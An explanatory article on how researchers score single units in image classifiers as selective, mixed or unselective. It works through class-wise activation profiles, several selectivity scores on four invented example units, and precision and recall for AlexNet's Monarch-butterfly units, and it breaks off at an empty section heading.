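# Selective and mixed units in image classifiers: sorting them by class responses, and why optimised images misdescribe mixed units

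## Units, class labels and the class-wise activation profile

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "Monarch butterfly". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled pictures. Each small part of the network, called a unit, produces a number for every picture, and that number tends to be higher for some classes than for others. Roughly, researchers call a unit selective when one class stands out, mixed when several do, and unselective when none does. They hope this sorting will show what each unit contributes to the network's answer. Researchers also study units through activation maximisation, a search for the picture that produces the highest possible output from a unit. This can mislead when several unrelated kinds of picture produce high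 outputs from the same unit. The sorting usually starts from the class-wise activation profile, a list of the unit's average outputs for each class.

### From a picture to one number per unit

Much of the early work on selectivity used AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, so it is a convenient network for learning the parts. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe its structure in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels passes through five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones. A layer is a set of units that all take their input from the layer before. The last layer has 1,000 units, one for each category, and a function called softmax turns their values into probabilities. The category with the highest probability is the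 network's answer.

A unit's activation is the number it produces for one picture. In a fully connected layer, the unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero. After a ReLU, an activation of zero means the unit is silent. Activations have no fixed upper limit and no common scale across units, so an activation of 40 may be ordinary for one unit and extreme for another.

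A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights. Each filter in AlexNet's first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels. The network moves it across the picture four pixels at a time and computes the same weighted sum at each position. These sums form a grid called the feature map, with high values where the picture resembles the filter's pattern. The first layer has 96 filters and therefore produces 96 maps, while the fifth has 256. A filter together with its map is called a channel.

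A neuron in a fully connected layer gives one number per image, but a channel gives a grid of numbers. Researchers usually treat the channel as a single unit and pool its map, which means reducing the grid to one number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, averaged over all positions. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did the same and specified that the averaging comes after the nonlinearity. The order matters. If a map holds just two values, −4 and 4, applying the ReLU first gives 0 and 4, which average to 2, whereas averaging first gives 0.

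Pooling also happens inside the network. AlexNet's max-pooling layers replace each small neighbourhood of a map with its largest value, which shrinks the map but keeps a coarse record of where things are. The pooling used to make a profile discards position entirely, and averaging also hides whether a response was strong in one place or weak everywhere. In a map with sixteen positions, a single response of 16 with zeros elsewhere averages to 1, and so does a response of 1 at every position. A channel that responds strongly to one small object can therefore get the same value as a channel that responds weakly to a texture covering the whole picture. Taking the maximum instead would give 16 and 1. Either choice is defensible, but profiles made with different pooling methods are not comparable.

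### Building the profile

With one number per unit per picture, the rest is bookkeeping. Take a set of labelled pictures, preferably ones that the network did not see in training. Run each picture through the network and write down the unit's activation. Group the activations by the label of the picture, and average each group. In symbols, the mean activation of a unit for class c is

μ(c) = (1 / n) × the sum of a(x) over all pictures x with label c,

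where a(x) is the unit's activation for picture x and n is the number of pictures with that label. The list of these means, one for each class, is the unit's class-wise activation profile. On ImageNet it has 1,000 entries, and AlexNet's first fully connected layer alone, with its 4,096 units, yields 4,096 such lists. Morcos and colleagues call the entries class-conditional mean activities.

A unit's class means depend on which images are used to compute them. Morcos and colleagues used the test set. Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept only the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. Excluding the misclassified photographs probably makes some units look more closely tied to a class than they would on the full set.

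Researchers mostly draw profiles for the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. Leavitt and Morcos left the final layer out of their analysis because training assigns a class to each of its units, which forces the unit to prefer that class. Training assigns no classes to hidden units, so a class preference there is a finding about what the network learned.

Four invented units, each with a profile over ten classes, will serve as a running example.

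| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit C | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Units A, B and C have the same highest mean, so that value cannot distinguish them. The average over all ten classes barely separates A (1.9) from B (2.0), or C (5.5) from D (5.0). The units differ in how their means are spread across the classes, and a score such as the class selectivity index has to reduce that pattern to one number. Unit C's means form a staircase partly because of the order in which the table lists the classes. Classes have no natural order, and the same ten means would look jagged if the table listed the classes alphabetically.

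### What the average discards

A unit can have a mean activation of 10 for a class in very different ways. Every picture in the class may give an activation of 10, half may give 20 and the other half 0, or one in ten may give 100 and the rest 0. The profile has the same entry in all three cases, though in the last the unit responds to something that most pictures in the class lack.

A jitterplot preserves information that is lost in the mean by showing one point for every picture. The horizontal axis gives the activation, while the vertical position is arbitrary and keeps the points from hiding one another. A different colour or symbol marks the class of interest. Gale and colleagues reproduce a jitterplot for a unit in a small recurrent network, which processes items in sequence. All the words containing the letter "j" lie to the right of all the other words.

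Gale and colleagues' plot for one AlexNet unit, number 1199 in the first fully connected layer, looks nothing like that. They give its mean activation for Monarch butterflies as 39.2 ± 0.6. The mean is taken over 1,241 photographs with activations from 0 to 95, and 72 of them (5.8%) give exactly zero. The 0.6 is probably a standard error, which measures uncertainty in the mean. If so, the standard deviation of the individual activations is about 21, more than half the mean. The butterflies do stand out, since about 83% of the photographs across all classes give zero. But a reader who saw only the class-wise profile would not know that some butterfly photographs give zero too.

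A jitterplot has a point for every picture, and a person has to look at it, which is feasible for a few units but impractical for thousands. So researchers tend to compute profiles for all units and draw jitterplots for the ones that look interesting.

### Tuning curves and grandmother cells

The profile resembles the tuning curve, neuroscientists' plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of a stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light into the animals' eyes. One neuron did not respond to a horizontal slit, but as they turned the slit towards the vertical, responses appeared and rose quickly to a maximum. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) describes the classical reading of such curves, in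 which a peak marks the neuron as selective for that property and a flat curve means that it carries no information about it. According to the same article, this approach has limited power to predict responses. Unlike angles, classes have no neighbouring values, so a peak in a class profile has a height but no width.

The grandmother cell is the extreme case of selectivity, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex and meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the name to a comic story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT in the late 1960s, about a surgeon who erases a patient's concept of his mother by removing all his "mother" neurons. Jerzy Konorski had already proposed a very similar idea seriously, calling the cells gnostic neurons. This is a local code, in which each neuron represents one thing. In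 a distributed code, each neuron responds to several things, perhaps to wrinkles, white hair or several old women, and only the pattern across the whole group identifies the grandmother. Recorded neurons tend to fall somewhere between the two. Gross notes that even the most selective face neurons usually fire, more weakly, to a variety of faces. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, show a human neuron that fired to photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in the *Rocky* films.

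The same argument continued, in the same terms, in research on artificial networks. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) links units with high class selectivity to a local code and units with low selectivity to a distributed one. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, still start from this debate in studying vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. Evidence is easier to collect from artificial networks. Hubel and Wiesel needed between two and nine hours for each of the 45 neurons they studied thoroughly, while a researcher with a trained network can record every unit's response to every picture in a dataset.

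### The choice of labels

A unit's profile depends on the chosen list of class labels, so it can change even when the network does not. ImageNet, for instance, has separate classes for school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. Suppose that the two classes that excite unit B are school bus and minibus, with equally many pictures in each. If another researcher merges them into a single class, "bus", the profile of unit B becomes one 10 followed by eight zeros. If the researcher instead splits the first class of unit A into two equal halves, its profile may begin 10, 10, or it may begin 20, 0 if only one half of the pictures excited the unit.

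A flat profile is especially hard to interpret for this reason. Unit D may not distinguish anything, or it may just as well respond to something equally common in all ten classes, such as bright sunlight, in which case different labels would reveal a peak. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) encountered this problem in CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. Some CLIP neurons responded clearly more strongly to certain features in a dataset of simple coloured shapes. Others did not, and the study's explanation is that the features they respond to were probably rare in the dataset or missing from it. The problem also arises in brain research. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* identified 314 human neurons that each responded to exactly one picture, and cautioned that any of the unresponsive neurons might have done the same if the right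 concept had been shown.

A profile requires labelled pictures, but the network doesn't need to have been trained on the labels, so it doesn't have to be a classifier. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) computed class means for the units of self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures without labels. *Feature contamination* (2024) did the same for two versions of CLIP, using the ImageNet validation pictures. One of these versions is a transformer, which divides the picture into patches. Each neuron in a transformer gives one value per patch, so its values can be averaged over the patches instead of over a feature map. The transformer's nonlinearity, GELU, can also output slightly negative values, so a class mean can fall below zero, which cannot happen after a ReLU.

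A peak in the class-wise activation profile means something a little different in self-supervised networks and CLIP than in a classifier. A classifier is trained to separate the classes in its label set, and this training may be why a hidden unit responds most strongly to one of them. A self-supervised network is trained without class labels, so a unit that responds most strongly to butterflies reflects a regularity in the images themselves. CLIP is somewhere in between, because its training captions often name the object in the image.

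## Scores that measure how strongly a unit prefers one class

Thousands of profiles are too many to read one by one, so researchers reduce each one to a score. The common scores discard different information, so the same unit can look highly selective on one score and mixed on another. Units A to D are simple enough to score by hand, which makes these disagreements easy to trace.

### The class selectivity index

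Morcos and colleagues adapted the class selectivity index from indices that neuroscientists use for single neurons. Let μ_max be the unit's highest class mean and μ_rest the average of its other class means. Then

class selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

The index is also called CCMAS, short for class-conditional mean activity selectivity. The numerator is the gap between the favourite class and the rest. Dividing by the sum removes the unit's scale, so a unit with activations around 40 can be compared with one whose activations are around 0.4. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, when all the class means are equal, to 1, when only one class produces any response.

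In unit A, the nine other classes average 1, so the index is (10 − 1)/(10 + 1), or 0.82. In unit B, the values for the other classes are one 10 and eight zeros, which average 1.11, so the index is 0.80. The index is 0.33 for unit C and 0 for unit D.

For a dead unit, one that never responds, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Leavitt and Morcos add 0.0000001 to the denominator, so that a dead unit scores 0. A unit that responds strongly and equally to everything also scores 0, so it helps to count dead units separately. Leavitt and Morcos chose this index partly because it is differentiable, so they could calculate how a small change in any weight would alter it. This let them add the index to the training objective and push selectivity up or down directly.

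The index can fall outside its usual range when activations can be negative, as after a GELU. If the top class mean is 0.3 and the others average −0.1, the index is 0.4/0.2, or 2. *Feature contamination* puts absolute values in the denominator and compares the top class with the mean over all classes, including the top one. The score then cannot exceed 1, but it is 1 whenever the top mean is positive and the overall mean is negative, however slight the preference, because the numerator and denominator are practically equal.

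### Why two peaks score almost the same as one

Unit A prefers one class and unit B prefers two, yet their scores differ by only 0.02. The same thing happens in general. Suppose that k of the C classes have the same mean, h, and that all the others have a mean of zero. The highest mean is h. Of the remaining C − 1 classes, k − 1 also have the mean h, so their average is h(k − 1)/(C − 1). Put these two values into the formula, cancel h, and multiply the top and bottom by C − 1. The result is

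index = (C − k) / (C + k − 2).

For unit B this is 8/10, as before. With 1,000 classes, one peak gives 1, two peaks give 0.998 and ten give 0.98. The index falls to 0.5 only when k reaches (C + 2)/3, so a unit would have to respond equally to 334 of the 1,000 classes. The index stays high because μ_rest is an average, and a second peak is just one of its 999 entries. If most units in a network score close to 1, they may respond to one class each, or to ten.

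A baseline, by contrast, lowers the index a good deal. A unit with a single peak of 10 and a mean response of 1 to each of the 999 other classes scores 0.82. A unit with a hundred equal peaks and no baseline gets the same score, though hardly anyone would put the two in the same category.

Another weakness, which Morcos and colleagues warn about, is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. For example, Unit C's mean activation is different for each class, so its activation helps to tell all ten classes apart, but its index is only 0.33. The index can also be high for a unit that is clearly mixed.

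### Lifetime sparseness and the effective number of classes

An alternative is to estimate how many classes a unit responds to. The effective number of classes is

N_eff = (Σμ)² / Σμ²,

where the sums run over all the class means. With k equal peaks of height h and zeros elsewhere, the top is k²h² and the bottom is kh², so the answer is exactly k. Unequal peaks give something in between. Means of 10 and 5 with zeros elsewhere give 225/125, or 1.8 classes. The lowest possible value is 1 and the highest is C.

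Neuroscientists use a rescaled version called lifetime sparseness. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* defines it for a neuron's responses to n stimuli, and the definition simplifies to

lifetime sparseness = (n − N_eff) / (n − 1).

The score is 1 if only one stimulus produces a response and 0 if all of them produce the same response. The stimuli need not lie along a scale, as angles do, so the formula applies equally well to gratings, films or class labels. Some researchers instead report N_eff/n, the Treves–Rolls sparseness, which is low for a selective neuron. A high "sparseness" can therefore mean high or low selectivity, depending on which definition a paper uses.

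Unit B has an effective number of exactly 2, unit C has 7.9 and unit D has 10. But unit A, which has a single peak, has 19²/109, or 3.3, which is more than unit B. This is because its nine small means of 1 together add almost as much to the sum as the peak does. The problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, a unit with a single peak of 10 over a baseline of 1 has 1009²/1099, or 926, effective classes, although its selectivity index is still 0.82.

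*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) derives the general result for brain cells. It considers a neuron that responds strongly to a small fraction of stimuli and weakly to the rest. As that fraction shrinks towards zero, the Treves–Rolls sparseness approaches 1/(1 + s²/r²), where r and s are the mean and standard deviation of the weak responses, so the limit doesn't depend on the strong responses. Magyar and Collins estimated that 93% of the cells in the human hippocampus respond to only about 0.1% of stimuli, and they wanted to explain why earlier work on macaques had reported a much higher average Treves–Rolls sparseness of 0.34. A weak but variable background response could produce the higher figure even in cells that very rarely respond strongly.

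Subtracting the lowest class mean from every entry corrects the score for unit A. Its profile becomes a 9 followed by nine zeros, and its effective number becomes 1, while unit B stays at 2. But unit D's profile becomes all zeros, so it no longer has an effective number. In real data, the lowest of 1,000 class means is also partly due to chance, so it may lie below the unit's usual baseline. The median would be more stable, but graded profiles have no obvious point where the baseline ends and the peaks begin, so the choice of what to subtract affects their scores. Unit C has 7.9 effective classes with no subtraction, 7.1 after subtracting the minimum, and 3.8 after subtracting the median and replacing negative values with zero.

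The selectivity index and sparseness give misleading scores for different profiles, so it makes sense to compute both. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) similarly scored AlexNet's units with a category selectivity index and sparseness.

Researchers often compute lifetime sparseness from single images instead of class means. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* used 2,000 random ImageNet pictures for the units of a deep network. Using single images captures variation within a class, which a class mean hides. Suppose a unit responds only to the first of ten classes, each with ten pictures. If every picture in that class gives a response of 10, the sparseness over the hundred pictures is 0.91. If one picture gives 100 and the other nine give 0, the sparseness is 1, though the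 class means are the same. But a score computed without labels can't distinguish a unit that responds to ten butterflies from one that responds just as strongly to ten unrelated pictures.

### The Rafegas index and the Neuron Feature image

In *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, Ivet Rafegas and her co-authors studied VGG-M, an ImageNet-trained classifier with five convolutional layers. For each unit, they collected up to 100 of the image crops that activated it most, keeping only those that reached at least 70% of the unit's maximum activation. Each crop covered the part of the picture that the unit takes its input from. They then averaged the crops pixel by pixel, weighting each by its activation divided by that maximum, and called the result the Neuron Feature. The average looks like a dog's face if the crops all show one in about the same position, but it is a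 blur if the crops vary a lot. A blur doesn't prove that the unit is mixed, because crops of butterflies in many different poses would probably blur too.

The class index uses the same crops and weights. Each class gets a share, which is the total weight of its crops divided by the total weight of all the crops. Starting with the largest share, add up the shares until they reach a preset level. M is the smallest number of classes that this takes. With N crops,

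Rafegas index = (N − M) / (N − 1).

The index is 1 if a single class is enough to reach the preset level and 0 if every crop comes from a different class. How much a stray crop matters depends on that level. With 99 ladybirds and one tomato, all of equal weight, M is 2 if the shares must reach 100% and 1 if they need only reach 95%. Rafegas and her co-authors set the level at 100% and used 100 crops. In the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-M, more than half of the units scored above 0.6, which corresponds to at most 40 classes among the 100 crops. About 20% of the layer's units had fewer than 20 classes.

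This formula has the same form as lifetime sparseness. It rescales the count M to fit between 0 and 1, which squeezes small counts together, so for M = 1, 2, 5 and 10 the index is 1, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.91. M itself is much easier to read, and the names of the M classes, which the method also yields, are more useful still. For example, a unit whose classes are school bus and minibus has the same index, 0.99, as one whose classes are school bus and jellyfish. The first unit probably responds to something that buses share, but the second is harder to explain.

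The Rafegas index depends on responses to individual pictures, so scoring the four example units requires an extra assumption. Suppose each class has 100 pictures and every picture produces exactly its class mean. Unit A's top 100 pictures all come from class 1, so M is 1. Unit B's top 100 come from 200 tied pictures in two classes, so M is 2. Unit C's top 100 all come from class 1, so M is again 1, even though the second class has a mean of 9. Real activations are more scattered, so some pictures from the second class would reach the top 100, but the index can still miss a second peak that is only slightly lower than the first.

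Unit D responds equally to everything. A random 100 of its 1,000 tied pictures will almost certainly include all ten classes, so M is 10 and the index is 0.91. The index is this high for an unselective unit because M can't exceed 10 when there are only ten classes. With 1,000 classes, 100 random pictures would come from about 95 of them and the index would be about 0.05. So the Rafegas index needs a dataset with many more classes than the few a selective unit might respond to.

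### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the label of a picture. It builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A quantity that always has the same value has an entropy of 0, a fair coin has 1 bit, and a choice among n equally likely options has log₂ n bits. For an activation T and a label Y,

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y),

where H(T) is the entropy of the activation and H(T | Y) is the entropy that remains once the label is known. The same number is also the reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from learning the activation. It is 0 if the two are unrelated. It cannot exceed the entropy of the label, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes and 9.97 bits for 1,000.

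Activations are continuous, so researchers usually divide them into bins and count how often each bin occurs with each label. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, mostly used two bins for ReLU units, one for zero and one for anything above zero. They found that finer bins made little difference in their small, fully connected networks. But two bins would not work for unit A. Its activation is always above zero, so every picture would fall into the same bin and the mutual information would be 0.

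If each level of activation has its own bin and every picture again gives its class mean, the mutual information is 0.47 bits for unit A, 0.72 for unit B, 3.32 for unit C and 0 for unit D. This almost reverses the selectivity index's order. Unit C scores highest because each class has its own level, so the activation identifies the class completely. Unit B scores higher than unit A because a response to two classes out of ten divides the pictures more evenly than a response to one. For k equal peaks, mutual information keeps rising until k is half the number of classes. High mutual information is therefore no evidence that a unit prefers one class. Among 1,000 classes, a perfect one-class unit has only 0.011 bits, while a unit that responds equally to 500 classes has 1 bit.

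Amjad and colleagues point out that a unit can be very useful for recognising one class and still have low mutual information. They propose a second score, Kullback–Leibler selectivity. For each class, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the unit's activations within the class and its activations over all pictures. The score is the largest of these divergences. If a unit has k equal peaks among C equally common classes and k is no more than half of C, the score is log₂(C/k). With 1,000 classes, that is 9.97 bits for one peak, 8.97 for two and 6.64 for ten. Each doubling of the number of peaks lowers the score by one bit, so it separates one peak from two far better than the selectivity index does. However, it doesn't separate unit C from unit A. Both get 3.32 bits, because C's top class is as easy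 to tell from the rest as A's.

The table collects the scores of the four units, under the same assumptions.

| Score | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Effective number of classes | 3.3 | 2 | 7.9 | 10 |
| Effective number after subtracting the minimum | 1 | 2 | 7.1 | undefined |
| Lifetime sparseness | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0 |
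| M | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Rafegas index | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.47 | 0.72 | 3.32 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler selectivity (bits) | 3.32 | 2.32 | 3.32 | 0 |

These scores treat units one at a time, so a unit that matters only in combination with another can score zero. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two classes and two units that are either on or off. Each unit is on equally often in both classes, so each has zero mutual information with the label. But together the units determine the class, because the image belongs to the first class when exactly one unit is on and to the second class otherwise.

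### How batch normalisation moved two scores in opposite directions

Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. During training it subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of pictures, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks with and without it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the networks without it, a large fraction of the channels had a high class selectivity index, and some channels were dead. The networks that used it had a substantially lower index and higher mutual information. Morcos and colleagues infer that batch normalisation makes channels less likely to respond mainly to one class and more likely to carry information about several.

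The two results would conflict only if both scores were meant to measure selectivity. A channel that responds to one class out of ten and has no baseline has a selectivity index of 1 and mutual information of 0.47 bits. If it comes to respond equally to five classes, the index drops to 0.38 and the mutual information rises to 1 bit.

The learned shift is one possible cause. Batch normalisation usually comes just before the ReLU, so a shift changes which values the ReLU replaces with zero. For example, if a channel's values before the ReLU are 3 for the first class and −1, −2 and so on down to −9 for the others, the ReLU leaves a 3 and nine zeros. If a shift raises all ten values by 5, the ReLU leaves 8, 4, 3, 2, 1 and five zeros. The selectivity index falls from 1 to 0.76, while mutual information rises from 0.47 to 2.16 bits. The filter still ranks the classes in the same order, but the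 ReLU no longer erases the differences among the next four classes. A shift could also add to the mutual information by reviving dead channels, but that would raise their selectivity index too, so it can't explain why the index fell.

A lower index alone would be weak evidence that class information had spread out. Adding 5 to every class mean of unit A cuts its index from 0.82 to 0.43, but its mutual information remains 0.47 bits. The rise in mutual information is therefore stronger evidence than the lower index. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) provides further support without using either score. It removed single units and recorded the largest loss of accuracy in any one class. The losses were smaller when the network had batch normalisation on all five convolutional layers, as expected if each unit carried less class-specific information.

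### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Many recent studies use entropy in some form. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides each class mean of a CIFAR-10 filter by the sum of the means, so that the profile adds up to 1. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this profile's entropy to its maximum, log 10. It runs from 0 for a flat profile to 1 for a single class. Like the effective number of classes, it is sensitive to a baseline. Unit A gets 0.25 and unit B gets 0.70, so unit B, which has two peaks, appears far more selective than unit A, which has one. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* uses entropy to find the most selective of 24,576 neurons in CLIP's image encoder, and studies those with the lowest entropy more closely.

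*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) measures how often a neuron responds rather than how strongly. For each neuron in an audio model, it records the proportion of sounds in each class that produce an activation above zero, and computes an entropy from these proportions. A few huge activations can't dominate this score, but a neuron with a small positive baseline would count as active for every sound, however high its peaks. Unit A would be completely unselective by this measure. The study also excludes the 5% of neurons with the least activation before looking for low entropy, presumably because a neuron that is rarely active can appear selective by chance.

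Mutual information measures preference better when it is computed for one concept at a time, with a yes-or-no label, as in *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models that process tables of data. If the concept is "class 1", unit A has 0.47 bits, the highest possible value, and unit B has only 0.27, because a strong response from unit B doesn't show which of its two classes is present. Rare concepts have low mutual information with every neuron, so the study then ranks each neuron against all the others for the same concept. Its selectivity score compares concepts within a fixed set, and according to the study, smaller sets tend to give higher values.

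Recent papers also build on the older measures. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) adapts the Rafegas method to colour, using pictures of colour words in coloured lettering on coloured backgrounds. It keeps the share of each colour label separate instead of combining them into a single index, so it can separate CLIP neurons that respond to a colour from neurons that respond to the word for it. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) uses lifetime sparseness to check a simpler measure, the proportion of units whose responses exceed a threshold. By both measures, larger models have sparser responses, across models with 2 to 2,048 units.

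When there are no suitable class labels, another model can be used to assess the images. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each vision neuron, with maps of where the neuron responded, and asked whether the images shared a single coherent visual feature. This method needs no label set, but like the Rafegas index it covers only the neuron's strongest responses.

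*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which looks for neurons that respond to particular emotional categories in a vision-language model, computes several scores. One is Cohen's d, the difference between a neuron's mean activation for the target class and its mean activation for neutral material, divided by their pooled standard deviation. Another measures how much more often the neuron is among the top 1% of its layer for the target class than for the control classes. A third divides the activations into bins and measures how certain the class is, given the bin. Unlike the class selectivity index, all three depend on how individual activations vary. A difference of 20 between two class means is large if the activations within each class typically vary by 5, and small if they vary by 40.

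## Why preferring a class is not the same as detecting it

A unit prefers a class if its mean activation is higher for that class than for any other. It detects the class if there is a threshold that its activation exceeds for every picture of the class and stays below for every other picture. A unit can prefer a class without detecting it, because a higher mean still allows some pictures of other classes to activate the unit more than some pictures of the preferred class.

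Suppose again that every picture produces exactly its class's mean activation. Unit C has a class selectivity index of only 0.33, but it detects class 1 perfectly because only that class exceeds a threshold of 9.5. Unit B has an index of 0.80 but can't detect class 1, since class 2 produces the same activation. Unit A detects class 1 only because of the assumption. It could have the same class means but give zero for nine-tenths of the pictures in class 1, and those pictures would then activate it less than any picture from the other classes.

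### Precision, recall and informedness

Few hidden units separate a class perfectly, so researchers need to measure how close a unit comes. For a given class and threshold, the pictures of the class that lie above the threshold are hits and those below it are misses. Pictures from other classes that lie above it are false alarms. Then

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses).

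Specificity is the share of the other classes' pictures that lie below the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share that lie above it. Informedness combines specificity with recall:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1 = recall − false positive rate.

Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 if pictures of the class are as likely as other pictures to exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 5, unit B has a recall of 1 for class 1 and a false positive rate of 1/9. Its informedness is therefore 0.89, although its precision is only 0.5.

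Localist selectivity is the strictest test. A unit is localist if every picture of one class activates it more than any picture from another class does. The recurrent unit that separated words containing "j" from all other words met the same standard. Recall at perfect precision is a graded version of this test. It is the fraction of a class's pictures that activate the unit more than every picture from other classes. A localist unit scores 1, but a single picture from another class that strongly activates the unit can bring an otherwise good detector close to 0.

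Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall". According to Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, this happens because some researchers use the unit to predict the label, as here, while others use the label to predict the unit's activation.

### The 60 images that activate a unit most

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used precision to argue that a network can learn to detect objects without object labels. They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as "bedroom". For each unit, paid raters looked at the 60 top images, cut down to the regions that drove the response. The raters named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit it. The unit's precision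 was the percentage of images that fit.

About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people, and six each detected a particular type of lamp, while 115 of the layer's 256 units detected no object. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was in the photographs (0.54).

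High precision among 60 images means that a unit's strongest responses go to one kind of thing. It doesn't measure how many lamps the unit misses or what else activates it moderately, and a unit could pass the 75% criterion on its top images alone. For some objects, Zhou and colleagues also used 8,220 fully annotated photographs to draw precision–recall curves, which show how precision changes as the threshold falls and recall rises.

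### Several measures on the same AlexNet units

Gale and colleagues compared these measures on a random sample of 5,210 AlexNet units, using the 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. The sample contained 233 units from the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 from the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 from the second (fc7). They defined precision as the share of a unit's 60 top images that had the most common ImageNet label among those images, instead of asking raters.

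In fc7, 1,487 units, about two-thirds of those sampled, had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No hidden unit in any of the three layers was localist. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for unit 255 in fc7, whose preferred class is the Monarch butterfly. This unit had an index of 0.9 and a precision of 0.97, but at least one picture of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch pictures did.

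*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, checks whether a high index identifies even one class. It recalculates the index using each unit's second-highest class in place of the highest. In fc7, the average fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. For one unit, it is hard to say which class it prefers, let alone detects: its index was 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its 100 top images was orangutans, with 14%.

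Recall at perfect precision errs in the other direction. The same 2019 paper applies it to AlexNet's output units, each trained to represent one class. The goldfinch unit, among the best of them, scored only 8.4% before the softmax, about the same as the best hidden unit, and 95.2% after it. The softmax compares each output with the other 999, so a picture that strongly activates the goldfinch unit gets a low goldfinch probability if another output is higher still. Before the softmax, a single threshold on the goldfinch unit separates the class poorly, even though the network classified every picture in the set correctly. A score of 0.08 therefore rules out the idea that a hidden unit recognises only Monarchs, but it can't show that the unit is useless for recognising them.

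### The Monarch unit at three thresholds

Unit 1199 in fc6, whose responses to Monarchs vary widely, has an index of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98. It is a Monarch detector by the 75% criterion. We can use Gale and colleagues' counts for this unit to estimate what happens as the threshold falls.

| Threshold | Monarchs above it | Other pictures above it | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Informedness |
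|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the top 60 | 59 | 1 | 5% | 0.0001% | 98% | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | at most 1,169 | at most 88,000 | at most 94% | at most 12% | at least 1.3% | 0.82 |
| Zero | 1,169 | about 120,000 | 94% | 17% | 1% | 0.77 |

Gale and colleagues stress that only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs are among the top 60 pictures. This is weak evidence against the unit being a Monarch detector, because even a perfect detector would have only 60 Monarchs there, or 4.8% of the class. The other two rows give stronger evidence. A threshold low enough to include most of the Monarchs also includes tens of thousands of other pictures, and no threshold above zero includes the 72 Monarchs that don't activate the unit.

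### What "over 99% false alarms" means

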